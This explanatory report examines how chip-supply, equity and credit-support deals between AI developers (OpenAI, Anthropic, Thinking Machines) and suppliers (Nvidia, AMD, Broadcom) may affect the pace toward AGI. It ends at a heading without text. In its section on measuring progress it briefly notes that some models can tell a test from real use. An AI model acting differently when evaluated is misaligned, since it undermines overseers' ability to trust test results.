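# Whether industry coordination on chips and compute accelerates progress toward artificial general intelligence

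## What computing power is and how companies coordinate to get it

Computing power, or compute, is the capacity to carry out calculations. Training an AI model takes an enormous number of calculations, and running it for users takes many more. Frontier developers (the companies that train today's most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) now plan hardware, data centres and finance together with their chip suppliers. They sign long-term purchase contracts, buy shares in one another, guarantee loans and design chips jointly.

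People disagree about whether this coordination speeds progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. The answer depends on whether coordination gives companies more compute than they would otherwise have had, and on how much faster AI improves with the extra compute. Both depend on who makes the chips, how much electricity the chips draw and what developers use them for.

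### From chip design to AI model

Current AI models mostly multiply and add numbers in very large tables. Most of these calculations can be done at the same time, so a chip that does thousands at once finishes far sooner than one that does them in order. Chips built to do this are called accelerators. Nvidia's and AMD's accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first made for video games. Google designed its tensor processing units (TPUs) for AI from the start.

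The supply chain begins with chip designers. Nvidia designs and sells chips but has other companies manufacture them. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* puts Nvidia's share of the market for AI GPUs above 80%. Thousands of engineers can spend years on a design, and a new generation comes out every one or two years. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also design AI chips, mainly for their own data centres.

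A foundry then turns the design into circuits on silicon wafers. For AI chips, the foundry is nearly always the Taiwanese company TSMC, whose leadership claimed in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI accelerators use its technology. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only seller of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

The processor's circuits would sit idle much of the time without a fast supply of data from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor. Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC usually does the packaging as well, joining processor and memory on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), which presents a dataset on chip inputs from the research institute Epoch AI, identifies packaging as the stage with the worst shortage in late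 2024 and early 2025. Memory then took its place, and Epoch AI expects that shortage to last through 2027. Spending to relieve a shortage at one stage therefore may not increase the number of finished accelerators, because another stage may have become the limit.

Server makers mount the accelerators in racks. One rack of Nvidia's newest generation, Vera Rubin, holds 72 GPUs, 36 general-purpose processors and the switches that connect them. Racks this dense need liquid cooling. A data centre is a set of buildings full of such racks. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the construction time for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at about two years. Electricity comes from the grid, on-site gas turbines or both, with diesel generators as backup.

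At the end of the chain, a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle rents the capacity to an AI developer. One company can work at several stages. Google designs accelerators, runs a cloud business and trains frontier models, so it supplies, buys from and competes with other companies in the chain.

### What a gigawatt amounts to

Companies usually state the size of a compute deal in gigawatts, the electrical power that the data centres will draw. One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, roughly the average electricity use of Seattle. Estimating the number of chips from this figure requires knowing how much power each chip uses and allowing for the power used by everything else in the building.

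MUFG's *AI Data Center Infrastructure* (2026), a chart from the Japanese bank, lists one Rubin GPU at 2,300 watts, nearly double the 1,200 watts of the earlier B200. Epoch AI estimates that the rest of the server multiplies the chip's power by 1.53, network switches and other equipment multiply the result by 1.14, and cooling and electrical losses at peak multiply it by 1.4. The combined factor is 2.44, so each Rubin GPU needs about 5.6 kilowatts of facility power, and one gigawatt supports about 178,000 of them.

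Epoch AI took those factors largely from the previous generation of servers, so they should be checked against Nvidia's plans for Vera Rubin. Nvidia plans for 227 kilowatts per rack at the highest power setting, or 3.15 kilowatts per GPU, including each GPU's share of the rest of the server. Adding only the network and cooling allowances gives 5.0 kilowatts per GPU, or 199,000 GPUs per gigawatt, so about 200,000 is a reasonable round figure.

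Nvidia's sales material gives a much higher figure of 40,000 Rubin GPUs for a 100-megawatt site, which would be 400,000 per gigawatt. Two assumptions explain most of the difference. Nvidia allows 10% for cooling and losses where Epoch AI allows 40%, and it counts on software that shifts power between chips so that an operator can install up to 40% more of them on the same supply. Nvidia describes this as an illustrative case for running finished models, says testing is still in progress, and acknowledges that training leaves less room to shift power.

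| Basis | Facility power per GPU | GPUs per gigawatt | Peak operations per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUFG's chip rating, Epoch AI's overheads | 5.6 kW | 178,000 | 1.0 × 10²⁹ |
| Nvidia's rack rating, Epoch AI's network and cooling overheads | 5.0 kW | 199,000 | 1.1 × 10²⁹ |
| Nvidia's power-sharing design | 2.5 kW | 400,000 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ |

The last column assumes that every chip runs at its theoretical maximum all year. For a Rubin GPU, that is 17.5 quadrillion (1.75 × 10¹⁶) operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Most frontier training runs use this format, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre estimates. Multiplying this rate by 200,000 chips and the 31.5 million seconds in a year gives 1.1 × 10²⁹ operations.

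No data centre achieves this. Epoch AI reports that AI data centres draw on average 60–80% of their capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. If we take 70% as a rough measure of working time, and assume that working chips reach 40% of their theoretical speed, the total for a gigawatt of Rubin GPUs falls to about 3 × 10²⁸ operations a year. That is about 60 times the 5 × 10²⁶ operations that Epoch AI estimates were used to train Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The 40% is an illustrative assumption and the least certain number in this estimate.

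Some announced gigawatt figures cover the whole facility, and others cover only the computing equipment (IT power). If the gigawatt is IT power, the same arithmetic gives about 280,000 GPUs, about 40% more than if it covers the whole facility. The number of chips is therefore uncertain even if the site opens on time.

A gigawatt is also about the power capacity of the largest single site in operation. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated in November, Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic, ranks first with about 1,037 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts. A gigawatt of facility power costs about $30 billion to build and equip, and roughly two thirds of that goes to computing hardware.

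### What developers do with compute

Training compute is the computing power a developer uses for the final training of a released model, such as the 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4. Developers use experimental compute for research trials. Before a large run, for instance, a team might train fifty small models on different mixtures of data to see which mixture works best. They use inference compute to run the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question.

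Inference compute now also affects what a model can do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes large gains on mathematics, science and software problems when a model computes for longer and writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The same chips can often be used for training, experiments and inference, so the size of a contract does not show whether a developer will use another gigawatt to train a larger model, try out more ideas or serve more customers.

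Better methods can substitute for chips. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. If a new training method reaches last year's test score with a third of the operations, efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a developer that doubles its chips and triples its efficiency has six times the effective compute.

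*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mainly by Google DeepMind researchers on what might follow AGI, divides growth in effective compute into three factors. Each year, hardware compute per dollar grows about 1.5 times, spending on hardware about 2.5 times, and algorithmic efficiency about 3 times. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which the report rounds down to tenfold growth a year, with considerable uncertainty about each factor. Supply deals and data-centre finance directly affect spending, and joint chip design directly affects hardware. They affect algorithms indirectly, because extra chips allow more experiments.

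### Kinds of coordination

"Coordination" here covers five kinds of arrangement, and a single deal often combines several. The simplest is a supply contract, in which a buyer commits to quantities and dates in advance. If the contract is take-or-pay, the buyer pays whether or not it uses the capacity. Another is an equity stake, which makes one company a part-owner of another, as when ASML invested in the French model developer Mistral.

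Credit support means that a stronger company takes on some of the risk of a weaker one's borrowing. It may guarantee a loan or give a residual value guarantee, which is a promise to cover part of the value of a building or chip fleet if the tenant or borrower fails. Credit support also includes directly financing a supplier's equipment. According to Epoch AI, large customers have reportedly offered SK Hynix money for new production lines and ASML machines.

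In joint chip design, engineers from a model developer and a chip company choose an accelerator's features together so that it suits the models it will run. Shared technical standards let equipment from different manufacturers fit together. For example, more than 80 companies support the rack design that Nvidia uses for Vera Rubin.

How competition law treats these arrangements depends partly on who the parties are. Most are between a buyer and a supplier, which competition lawyers call vertical agreements. The OECD notes that in most jurisdictions these are not unlawful in themselves. Authorities look at their economic effects, such as whether an exclusive contract keeps rivals from getting chips. Agreements between companies at the same stage of the supply chain are called horizontal, and they raise a more immediate concern because rivals who share information or plan output together can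 restrict supply.

Between 1998 and 2002, the makers of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, fixed prices in an international cartel. In the United States, Samsung paid a $300 million fine and Hynix, now SK Hynix, paid $185 million. Micron received immunity in Europe for exposing the scheme. These are the three companies that make high-bandwidth memory today. The OECD considers collusion more likely in mature markets for interchangeable products than at the leading edge, where technology changes quickly and one company often dominates each stage of the supply chain.

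The two classes are harder to separate when one company fills several roles. A cloud company that trains its own models competes with the developers that rent its chips. Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission warned in January 2025 that partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers give the providers sensitive technical and business information that others lack. A contract that is formally vertical can therefore still pass knowledge from one rival to another.

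### Measuring progress towards AGI

There is no agreed test for AGI, partly because people disagree about how capable a system must be to qualify. Genewein and colleagues use the term for a system with at least median human performance on a very broad range of cognitive tasks. A system could meet that definition years before it met a stricter one that required the performance of skilled people.

Agreeing on a definition would not be enough, because a test has a limited number of tasks and cannot cover the open-ended range of work that "general" implies. Bengio and colleagues point out that models which answer expert-level science questions may fail to count the objects in a picture, so the result depends heavily on which tasks the examiners pick. Some models can also distinguish a test from real use, which makes a good score harder to trust. Once the best models get nearly everything right,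 a test is no longer useful for measuring progress.

Researchers therefore rely on substitutes. The most common are scores on fixed sets of problems (benchmarks) and statistical indexes that combine many benchmarks into one scale, which lets researchers compare old and new models. Another is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

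A time horizon should always be reported with its success rate, since a stricter rate gives a shorter horizon for the same model. Bengio and colleagues were using a stricter standard than 50% when they wrote in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some half-hour programming tasks, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. All these measures track progress on tasks that someone can set and mark, and it's an open question how well they track other intellectual work.

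Genewein and colleagues list achievements of frontier systems up to November 2026, including a proof about the breakdown of fluid-flow equations, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and draft fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. OpenAI itself reported the mathematical and security results. Genewein and colleagues still describe AGI as a future development, perhaps a decade or less away.

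## The partnerships between AI developers and chip suppliers

AI developers first got large-scale compute by partnering with cloud companies. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and Amazon and Google both invested in Anthropic in 2023. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered all five companies to provide information about these partnerships, and its staff published their findings a year later.

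The staff found that the cloud companies had received shares and, depending on the deal, a claim on some of the developer's revenue, a right to be consulted on certain decisions, or some exclusivity. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud services, so much of the money came back to the investor as sales. In exchange, the developers got access to chips, sometimes at a discount. The staff worried that other developers could find it harder to get chips and engineers, and that a developer tied to one cloud by contract and software would find it expensive to leave. The staff were studying possible effects and did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

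Amazon's latest deal with Anthropic, from April 2026, has the same structure on a larger scale. According to the investment firm InterCapital, Amazon promised to invest up to $25 billion on top of the $8 billion it had already put in, with $5 billion paid immediately and the rest tied to milestones. Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, for up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the agreements also limit Amazon's stake to 12%.

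Since late 2025 the chip companies have made similar deals directly with developers.

### OpenAI's deals with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom

In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Nvidia said it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as each gigawatt came into use. People still quote that figure, but the letter did not bind either side to the full deal, and Nvidia warned shareholders that November that the companies might never reach a final agreement. In February 2026, Nvidia instead agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI as part of a larger funding round.

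The AMD deal came two weeks after the letter and was a binding agreement from the start. OpenAI committed to deploying 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs over several generations, starting with the first gigawatt in the second half of 2026 (OpenAI, 2025). AMD's finance chief expected the deal to bring in tens of billions of dollars in revenue. In return for the order, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares.

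A warrant is a right to buy shares from the company that issues them, at a price fixed in advance. OpenAI's price is one cent per share, according to AMD's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), so the shares are nearly free if OpenAI earns them. The warrant vests, or becomes usable, in portions. The first portion vests when the first gigawatt is deployed, and later portions vest as OpenAI's purchases grow to 6 gigawatts. Vesting also requires AMD's share price to reach set targets, which rise to $600 for the last portion, and OpenAI to meet technical and commercial milestones. Once a portion has vested, OpenAI can buy the shares and either keep them or sell them, for example to help pay for more chips.

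The warrant works like a volume discount that AMD pays in shares. Suppose the 160 million shares vested in six equal portions, one for each gigawatt, and AMD's shares traded at $200. Each portion of about 27 million shares would be worth about $5.3 billion. A gigawatt needs roughly $20 billion of computing hardware on the estimate used earlier, so OpenAI would get back about a quarter of that cost. AMD spends almost no cash on the discount. Its existing shareholders bear the cost because they end up owning a smaller part of the company. If AMD's shares miss the price targets, OpenAI gets no discount on the chips it has bought.

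The Broadcom deal, announced in October 2025, is for 10 gigawatts of accelerators that OpenAI designs and Broadcom develops and supplies. The companies planned to install the first racks in the second half of 2026 and to finish by the end of 2029. They already had agreements to develop and supply the chips, but had signed only a term sheet, an outline of a future contract, for deploying the racks. In December 2025, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors he expected little of the 10 gigawatts in 2026 and most of it from 2027 to 2029.

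### Nvidia's guarantee for the Ohio campus

Nvidia's largest published promise in support of OpenAI is a guarantee for a data-centre campus in Pike County, Ohio, announced on 17 August 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026). SB Energy, a developer whose investors include SoftBank and OpenAI, will build, own and operate the campus and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. The initial plan is for 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment, with the first capacity due in 2028. Nvidia has an option to back another 3.75 gigawatts. SB Energy and SoftBank also plan to build at least 10 gigawatts of new electricity generation.

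In exchange for its support, Nvidia becomes the only supplier of computing equipment on the campus. It expects each generation of hardware there to use about 1.5 million GPUs and bring in $150–200 billion in revenue, according to the investor site Webull. Operators replace chips far more often than buildings, so Nvidia could receive several such orders over a 20-year lease.

Nvidia had considered guaranteeing roughly $250 billion, according to Fortune (2026), but the figure was less than $120 billion three days before the signing, and the final cap was $105 billion. Fortune connects the reduction to investors' concern about circular financing, in which a supplier funds the customers who buy its products. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, denied in a post the same day that the deal was circular, writing "No. OpenAI will pay the lease" (quoted in the newsletter The State of AI).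 Huang resigned on 12 November, and Engadget's *Jensen Huang is out as NVIDIA CEO* names finance chief Colette Kress as interim chief executive. The new chair of the board said he expected customer commitments to continue without interruption.

SB Energy needs Nvidia's backing because lenders have reason to doubt the credit of its tenant, OpenAI. Perera (2026), a newsletter writer who reviewed the exhibits to SB Energy's registration statement, reports that the company counts OpenAI among tenants whose guarantors lack investment-grade credit ratings. SB Energy's data-centre business has not yet earned revenue, and the company says its ability to finance the campus depends in significant part on Nvidia's guarantee.

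Nvidia's promise is a residual value guarantee. It has signed one for each of nine buildings, and the $105 billion cap covers all nine together. For Building 1, the sequence would run as follows:

1. SB Energy finishes the building and has it ready for service. Until then the guarantee has no effect. Nvidia expects the first to take effect in its fiscal year 2029, which begins on 31 January 2028.
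2. The tenant, an OpenAI affiliate called Vela I Holdings, stops paying rent. Another OpenAI company, OpenAI Global, has guaranteed the lease. The landlord sends a default notice to the tenant and a copy to Nvidia.
3. The tenant has a set period in which to pay, and after that Nvidia has its own period. Nvidia could pay the rent to keep the lease alive, but it has no obligation to do so.
4. If nobody pays, Nvidia checks the landlord's claim and may choose among several remedies.
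5. If SB Energy cannot re-let or resell the site at a similar value, Nvidia pays the shortfall.

As a hypothetical example, suppose OpenAI defaults and the best offer for a building with a guaranteed value of $10 billion is $7 billion. Nvidia would owe the $3 billion difference. If the building sold for $10 billion or more, Nvidia would owe nothing, despite the default.

*Nvidia Guaranteed Up to $105B on OpenAI's Ohio Lease*, by the share-trading company Augment, points out that two things have to go wrong before Nvidia pays, so its expected loss is well below $105 billion. This is correct, but the two aren't independent. OpenAI would be most likely to default if demand for AI computing collapsed, which would also make an enormous data centre in rural Ohio hard to let to anyone else. Nvidia would therefore be most likely to have to pay when its own sales were falling.

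It may also protect lenders less than its size suggests. Perera notes a clause that lets a landlord sell a building and keep the right to any later payment from Nvidia. The new owner and its bank could then have an empty building while Nvidia paid the previous owner. Nobody is known to have used the clause.

By 17 November, Nvidia had paid nothing under the Ohio guarantees, but in August it had paid $1.5 billion for shares that SB Energy will deliver later. If SB Energy goes public, Nvidia will get those shares at 90% of the offer price, so they would be worth about $1.67 billion at the full offer price. Nvidia has also agreed to buy about $1.5 billion more in shares at full price if SB Energy raises at least that much by selling new shares.

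The Ohio deal may become a model for others. Nvidia has announced partnerships with six investment firms, including Apollo, BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to raise more than $500 billion in outside capital for AI infrastructure over time. The partnerships were still subject to final agreements when Nvidia announced them.

### Anthropic's leases of Google chips

Anthropic has spread its orders over more suppliers than OpenAI has. One reason is that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly see Anthropic as a competitor and have been unwilling to provide all the capacity it wants, according to the company's draft prospectus, as reported by the *Wall Street Journal* and relayed in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*.

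The largest arrangement is for Google's TPUs, which Broadcom supplies and helps design. In April 2026, Anthropic called its expanded agreement with the two companies its most significant compute commitment to date. InterCapital puts the size at about 3.5 gigawatts, supplied from 2027 to 2031. Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips* reports that Anthropic's prospectus later disclosed a five-year, $125.2 billion lease of TPU capacity and up to $42 billion in loans from Broadcom, which could cover about a third of the lease.

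In this arrangement, the chips belong to a new company set up for the purpose, not to a cloud company. It borrows money to buy the chips and leases them to Anthropic, whose rent repays the lenders. Anthropic doesn't need to raise the purchase price itself, and the chip supplier is paid on delivery. The lenders bear the risk that Anthropic stops paying, which they accept partly because the supplier has promised to share the loss.

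Apollo and Blackstone arranged an early version in mid-2026. In June, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described a plan for a company to sell about $36 billion of debt in three classes to buy TPUs for sites in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. Broadcom would back the safer classes. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* later put the company's debt at about $35 billion, of which Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion.

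A bigger deal followed on 26 October. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, which summarises a *Fortune* article, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone will finance a $63 billion company that will buy Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. Deliveries are due to start in 2027, so the financing probably pays for part of the $125.2 billion lease.

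If Anthropic defaults, the lenders can sell the equipment, and Broadcom covers any gap between the sale price and 72.5% of the amount still outstanding. Suppose $50 billion is outstanding, so the threshold is $36.25 billion. If the equipment sells for $20 billion, Broadcom pays $16.25 billion and the lenders lose $13.75 billion. If it sells for $40 billion, Broadcom pays nothing and the lenders lose $10 billion. Broadcom would pay at most about $43 billion, and only if the equipment were worthless.

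Chips lose value faster than buildings, so the resale price matters more here than in Ohio. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA told *Fortune* that TPUs are riskier to lease again than Nvidia's GPUs because fewer companies have software that runs on them. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, thinks Broadcom has to offer this kind of support anyway to compete with Nvidia, which backs some of its own customers.

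Broadcom's $42 billion loan lets Anthropic give Broadcom convertible notes, which are debts that can turn into shares, instead of paying all of a quarter's rent in cash. The standard interest rate is 9%, and the interest compounds rather than being paid in cash, so $1 billion of deferred rent would grow to $1.54 billion after five years. If Anthropic misses revenue conditions in the agreement, the rate rises to 13%, and the same debt would grow to $1.84 billion. The notes can then also convert into shares at 85% of the market price, so each dollar of debt would buy about $1.18 worth of shares.

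This financing is cheapest for Anthropic when its business is going well, and it gives less protection in a crisis than its size suggests. Anthropic has already had to put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit, and may have to add more. After certain defaults, much of the remaining rent would fall due at once, and Anthropic would have limited ability to pay it with notes. Anthropic's prospectus describes Broadcom's role as both hardware supplier and lender as a potential conflict of interest.

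Broadcom has also become dependent on Anthropic. It expects about $115 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2027, with Anthropic as its largest compute customer that year.

### Other suppliers and a smaller developer

In July 2026, Anthropic agreed to buy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's MI450 GPUs, with deployment to start in the first half of 2027. AMD will invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to speed up its software work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026). The investment makes AMD a part-owner of Anthropic, whereas AMD's earlier deal with OpenAI allows OpenAI to become a part-owner of AMD. AMD has found other large buyers since the OpenAI deal, including Meta, which in February announced plans for up to 6 gigawatts.

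Anthropic also rents the Colossus computing clusters from SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI business. The clusters already exist, so Anthropic does not have to wait for construction. The contract began in May 2026 at $1.25 billion a month, or up to $45 billion through May 2029. By October, further agreements had raised the maximum to $120.5 billion. Either side could end the original contract with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic may spend much less than the maximum.

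Nscale's deal with Anthropic shows that a signed contract can be far from a working data centre. Nscale is a British company that rents out AI computing, and Nvidia is one of its investors. In August, Anthropic signed a $45 billion contract for capacity at a 460-megawatt site that Nscale plans to build in West Virginia. The News International's *Nvidia in talks to back Nscale's $45bn Anthropic deal* reports that, at the end of October, Nscale had not secured the money to build or equip even the first building. Anthropic can withdraw if the financing isn't in place by a set deadline.

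Nvidia was in talks to give Nscale a residual value guarantee like the ones in Ohio, but the two companies had not signed anything. Bond investors had largely stopped lending to AI cloud companies like Nscale. Work at the site stopped for three days in September after runoff flooded neighbouring houses, and the project has received ten violation notices over stormwater. Nscale and Anthropic were nevertheless discussing a second contract of the same size.

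Smaller developers have made such deals too. Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati co-founded, announced a partnership with Nvidia in March 2026. The company plans to deploy at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, starting in early 2027, and the two companies will also work on training and serving systems designed for Nvidia's hardware (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026). Nvidia also made a "significant investment" in the company, but the announcement doesn't give an amount.

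At about $30 billion per gigawatt, the plan is very large for a young company. The companies did not announce who will own the data centre, who will pay for it, or how much of the gigawatt is a firm order. If Nvidia's investment covers only a small part of the cost, Thinking Machines will also need lenders or a landlord, who will ask the same questions about its credit that SB Energy's lenders ask about OpenAI's.

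### How much Anthropic has committed to spend

Press reports put Anthropic's total commitments at anywhere from $518 billion to $900.9 billion. Most of the difference comes from what each total includes, but Anthropic also kept signing deals over the weeks when the reports appeared.

| Total | Date in 2026 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | 29 September | Six partners named in a confidential draft prospectus |
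| Over $600 billion | October | A later account of the draft, including smaller cloud companies |
| $542–567 billion | 26 October | $417 billion of agreements plus $125–150 billion of reserved capacity |
| About $800 billion | 26–29 October | News outlets' own sums from the public prospectus |
| $895.4 billion | 2 November | Anthropic's own total of purchase commitments and leases |
| $900.9 billion | 10 November | The same total, updated |

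The lowest figure comes from a Reuters report, published by CNA as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be canceled*. The report lists $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion for Broadcom-related leases, up to $84.5 billion for Musk's company and about $20 billion for AMD, which add up to $518.2 billion. The first four, which Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity, make up 80% of the total, matching the share Reuters gives. Adding $86 billion for Nvidia chips rented through smaller companies such as Nscale and Lambda produces the *Wall Street Journal*'s figure of more than $600 billion.

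Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October but redacted the total of its computing commitments, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, so reporters had to calculate it themselves. Forlini's (2026) *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* gave the lower figure. Forlini added $417 billion of agreements to the $125–150 billion that Anthropic had reserved for later years, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*.

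MarketWatch put the total at $807 billion, and *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) put it at about $800 billion. Taking the maximum value of every named deal produces a sum of that size. *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (Infobae, 2026) lists higher amounts than the September draft for Google ($121.3 billion), Microsoft ($44.9 billion) and SpaceX ($120.5 billion). With Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale, Lambda and AMD, the named deals come to about $664 billion, and adding the reserved Google chips gives $789–814 billion. This reconstruction may not match either outlet's exact method, but it shows that a total near $800 billion includes money Anthropic may never have to pay.

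The November figures are Anthropic's own and cover contracts that run until 2045. They exclude the reserved Google chips but are still higher than any of the earlier totals. The suppliers that Infobae names account for about $644 billion of the $895.4 billion. Leases of data-centre sites and power probably make up much of the remaining $250 billion or so, because Anthropic has started to arrange its own data centres and some of its power deals run for 20 years.

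For most purposes, $900.9 billion is the best total to use for Anthropic's compute commitments, but the amount isn't fixed. In the previous version of the filing, $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total was subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and regulatory approval. The remaining $680 billion or so has fewer ways to withdraw. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion, about half the total, before the end of 2030 and the rest later, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

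The amount due soonest is a better guide to the next few years. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months to 30 September 2027, about four times the annualized rate of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. It spent $8.9 billion on compute in that half-year, less than a third of it to serve customers. At the end of September 2026 it had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments.

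Anthropic also planned to raise more money, some of it from its suppliers. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the partners due to buy $26 billion of shares alongside Anthropic's initial public offering. The company's fixed payments also affect how easily it could slow down for safety reasons.

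### Announced, contracted and operating capacity

Companies can announce or sign a large deal long before it supplies any computing. The table separates what they have announced, what they have signed, and what is running. "Contracted" means a binding agreement exists, even if one side can still cancel it or the building has no financing.

| Deal | Announced | Contracted | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|
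| OpenAI and Nvidia, letter of intent | 10 GW | None under the letter | None under the letter |
| OpenAI and AMD | 6 GW | 6 GW, bought in stages | None confirmed; first gigawatt due to start in late 2026 |
| OpenAI and Broadcom | 10 GW | Chip development and supply; term sheet for racks | None confirmed; most due 2027–2029 |
| OpenAI, SB Energy and Nvidia, Ohio | 8 GW of computing equipment | Nvidia guarantees for 4.25 GW | None; first capacity due 2028 |
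| Anthropic, Google and Broadcom | About 3.5 GW | Five-year lease worth $125.2 billion | None of the new capacity; due from 2027 |
| Anthropic and Amazon | Up to 5 GW | $110 billion minimum spending | About 1 GW at New Carlisle, begun before this deal |
| Anthropic and SpaceX | Access to existing clusters | Up to $120.5 billion, cancellable | Clusters running; Anthropic's share unclear |
| Anthropic and AMD | Up to 2 GW | Supply expected to exceed $20 billion | None; due from first half of 2027 |
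| Anthropic and Nscale, West Virginia | 460 MW | $45 billion, conditional on financing | None |
| Thinking Machines and Nvidia | At least 1 GW | Firm amount not announced | None; due from early 2027 |

The clearest cases of operating capacity are Amazon's site in Indiana and the SpaceX clusters, both of which were built or under construction before the 2026 deals that now cover them. Nearly everything else depends on equipment due between late 2026 and 2031. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that by 30 June 2026, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, but had spent only $482 million on its own property and equipment in the first half of the year.

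The entries in the "announced" column can't be reliably added up because they may overlap. OpenAI's four entries total 34 gigawatts, more than Epoch AI's estimate for all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, but three are for chips and the fourth, in Ohio, is for buildings to house chips. Some of the Nvidia systems described in the 2025 letter could be installed in Ohio, in which case the total counts them twice. The Ohio figure also covers only IT power. With the cooling and electrical overhead used earlier, a full campus would draw about 11 gigawatts at peak.

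## Four views of what the partnerships do

Some people think the deals bring the benefits of AI sooner, and welcome that. Others agree that the deals speed up progress but think safety work cannot keep up. A third group doubts that the deals change the pace much, and a fourth wants companies and governments to be able to set the pace together. One person can hold more than one of these views. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued for speed when announcing chip deals and has also said that the industry needs to slow down.

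### More compute brings the benefits sooner

When OpenAI and AMD announced their 6-gigawatt agreement in October 2025, Altman called it "a major step in building the compute capacity needed to realize AI's full potential". He expected AMD's chips to speed up progress and bring the benefits of advanced AI to everyone faster. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said the deal made possible "the world's most ambitious AI buildout". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in OpenAI's announcement that working with AMD would let the company supply useful tools to people everywhere.

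These statements contain two claims, that AI will become more capable sooner and that more people will be able to use it. Both follow if compute is the scarce input. A developer short of chips has to choose between training its next model, running experiments and serving customers, and with another gigawatt it can do more of all three.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang based his case on what AI might discover, calling it "the most powerful knowledge discovery instrument in human history" in the March 2026 announcement with Thinking Machines Lab. Mira Murati said the partnership would speed up her company's work on AI "that people can shape and make their own". The companies also promised wider access to frontier AI and open models for businesses, research institutions and scientists. Their deal therefore supports another argument for partnerships, that a supplier's backing can help a young company compete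 with the largest developers.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now wants to slow AI development, but he also gives a personal argument for speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, many people would die because of even a one-year delay.

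Amodei shares the premise that compute drives progress. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said he still held "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he wrote down in 2017. It holds that compute, data and a few other basic inputs matter much more than clever techniques. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

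None of the executives mentions AGI in the two deal announcements. Altman has discussed it elsewhere, arguing that building early could make later progress more gradual because less unused computing power would be available for a sudden jump. The announcements are also promotional documents from companies that gain from the deals, and they contain no estimate of how much sooner anything will happen. AMD's finance chief, Jean Hu, made the most specific claim, that the agreement would accelerate OpenAI's infrastructure buildout. Even if she is right, AI progress speeds up only if the buildout adds to the world's usable compute and the extra compute noticeably improves AI.

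### Safety work falls behind

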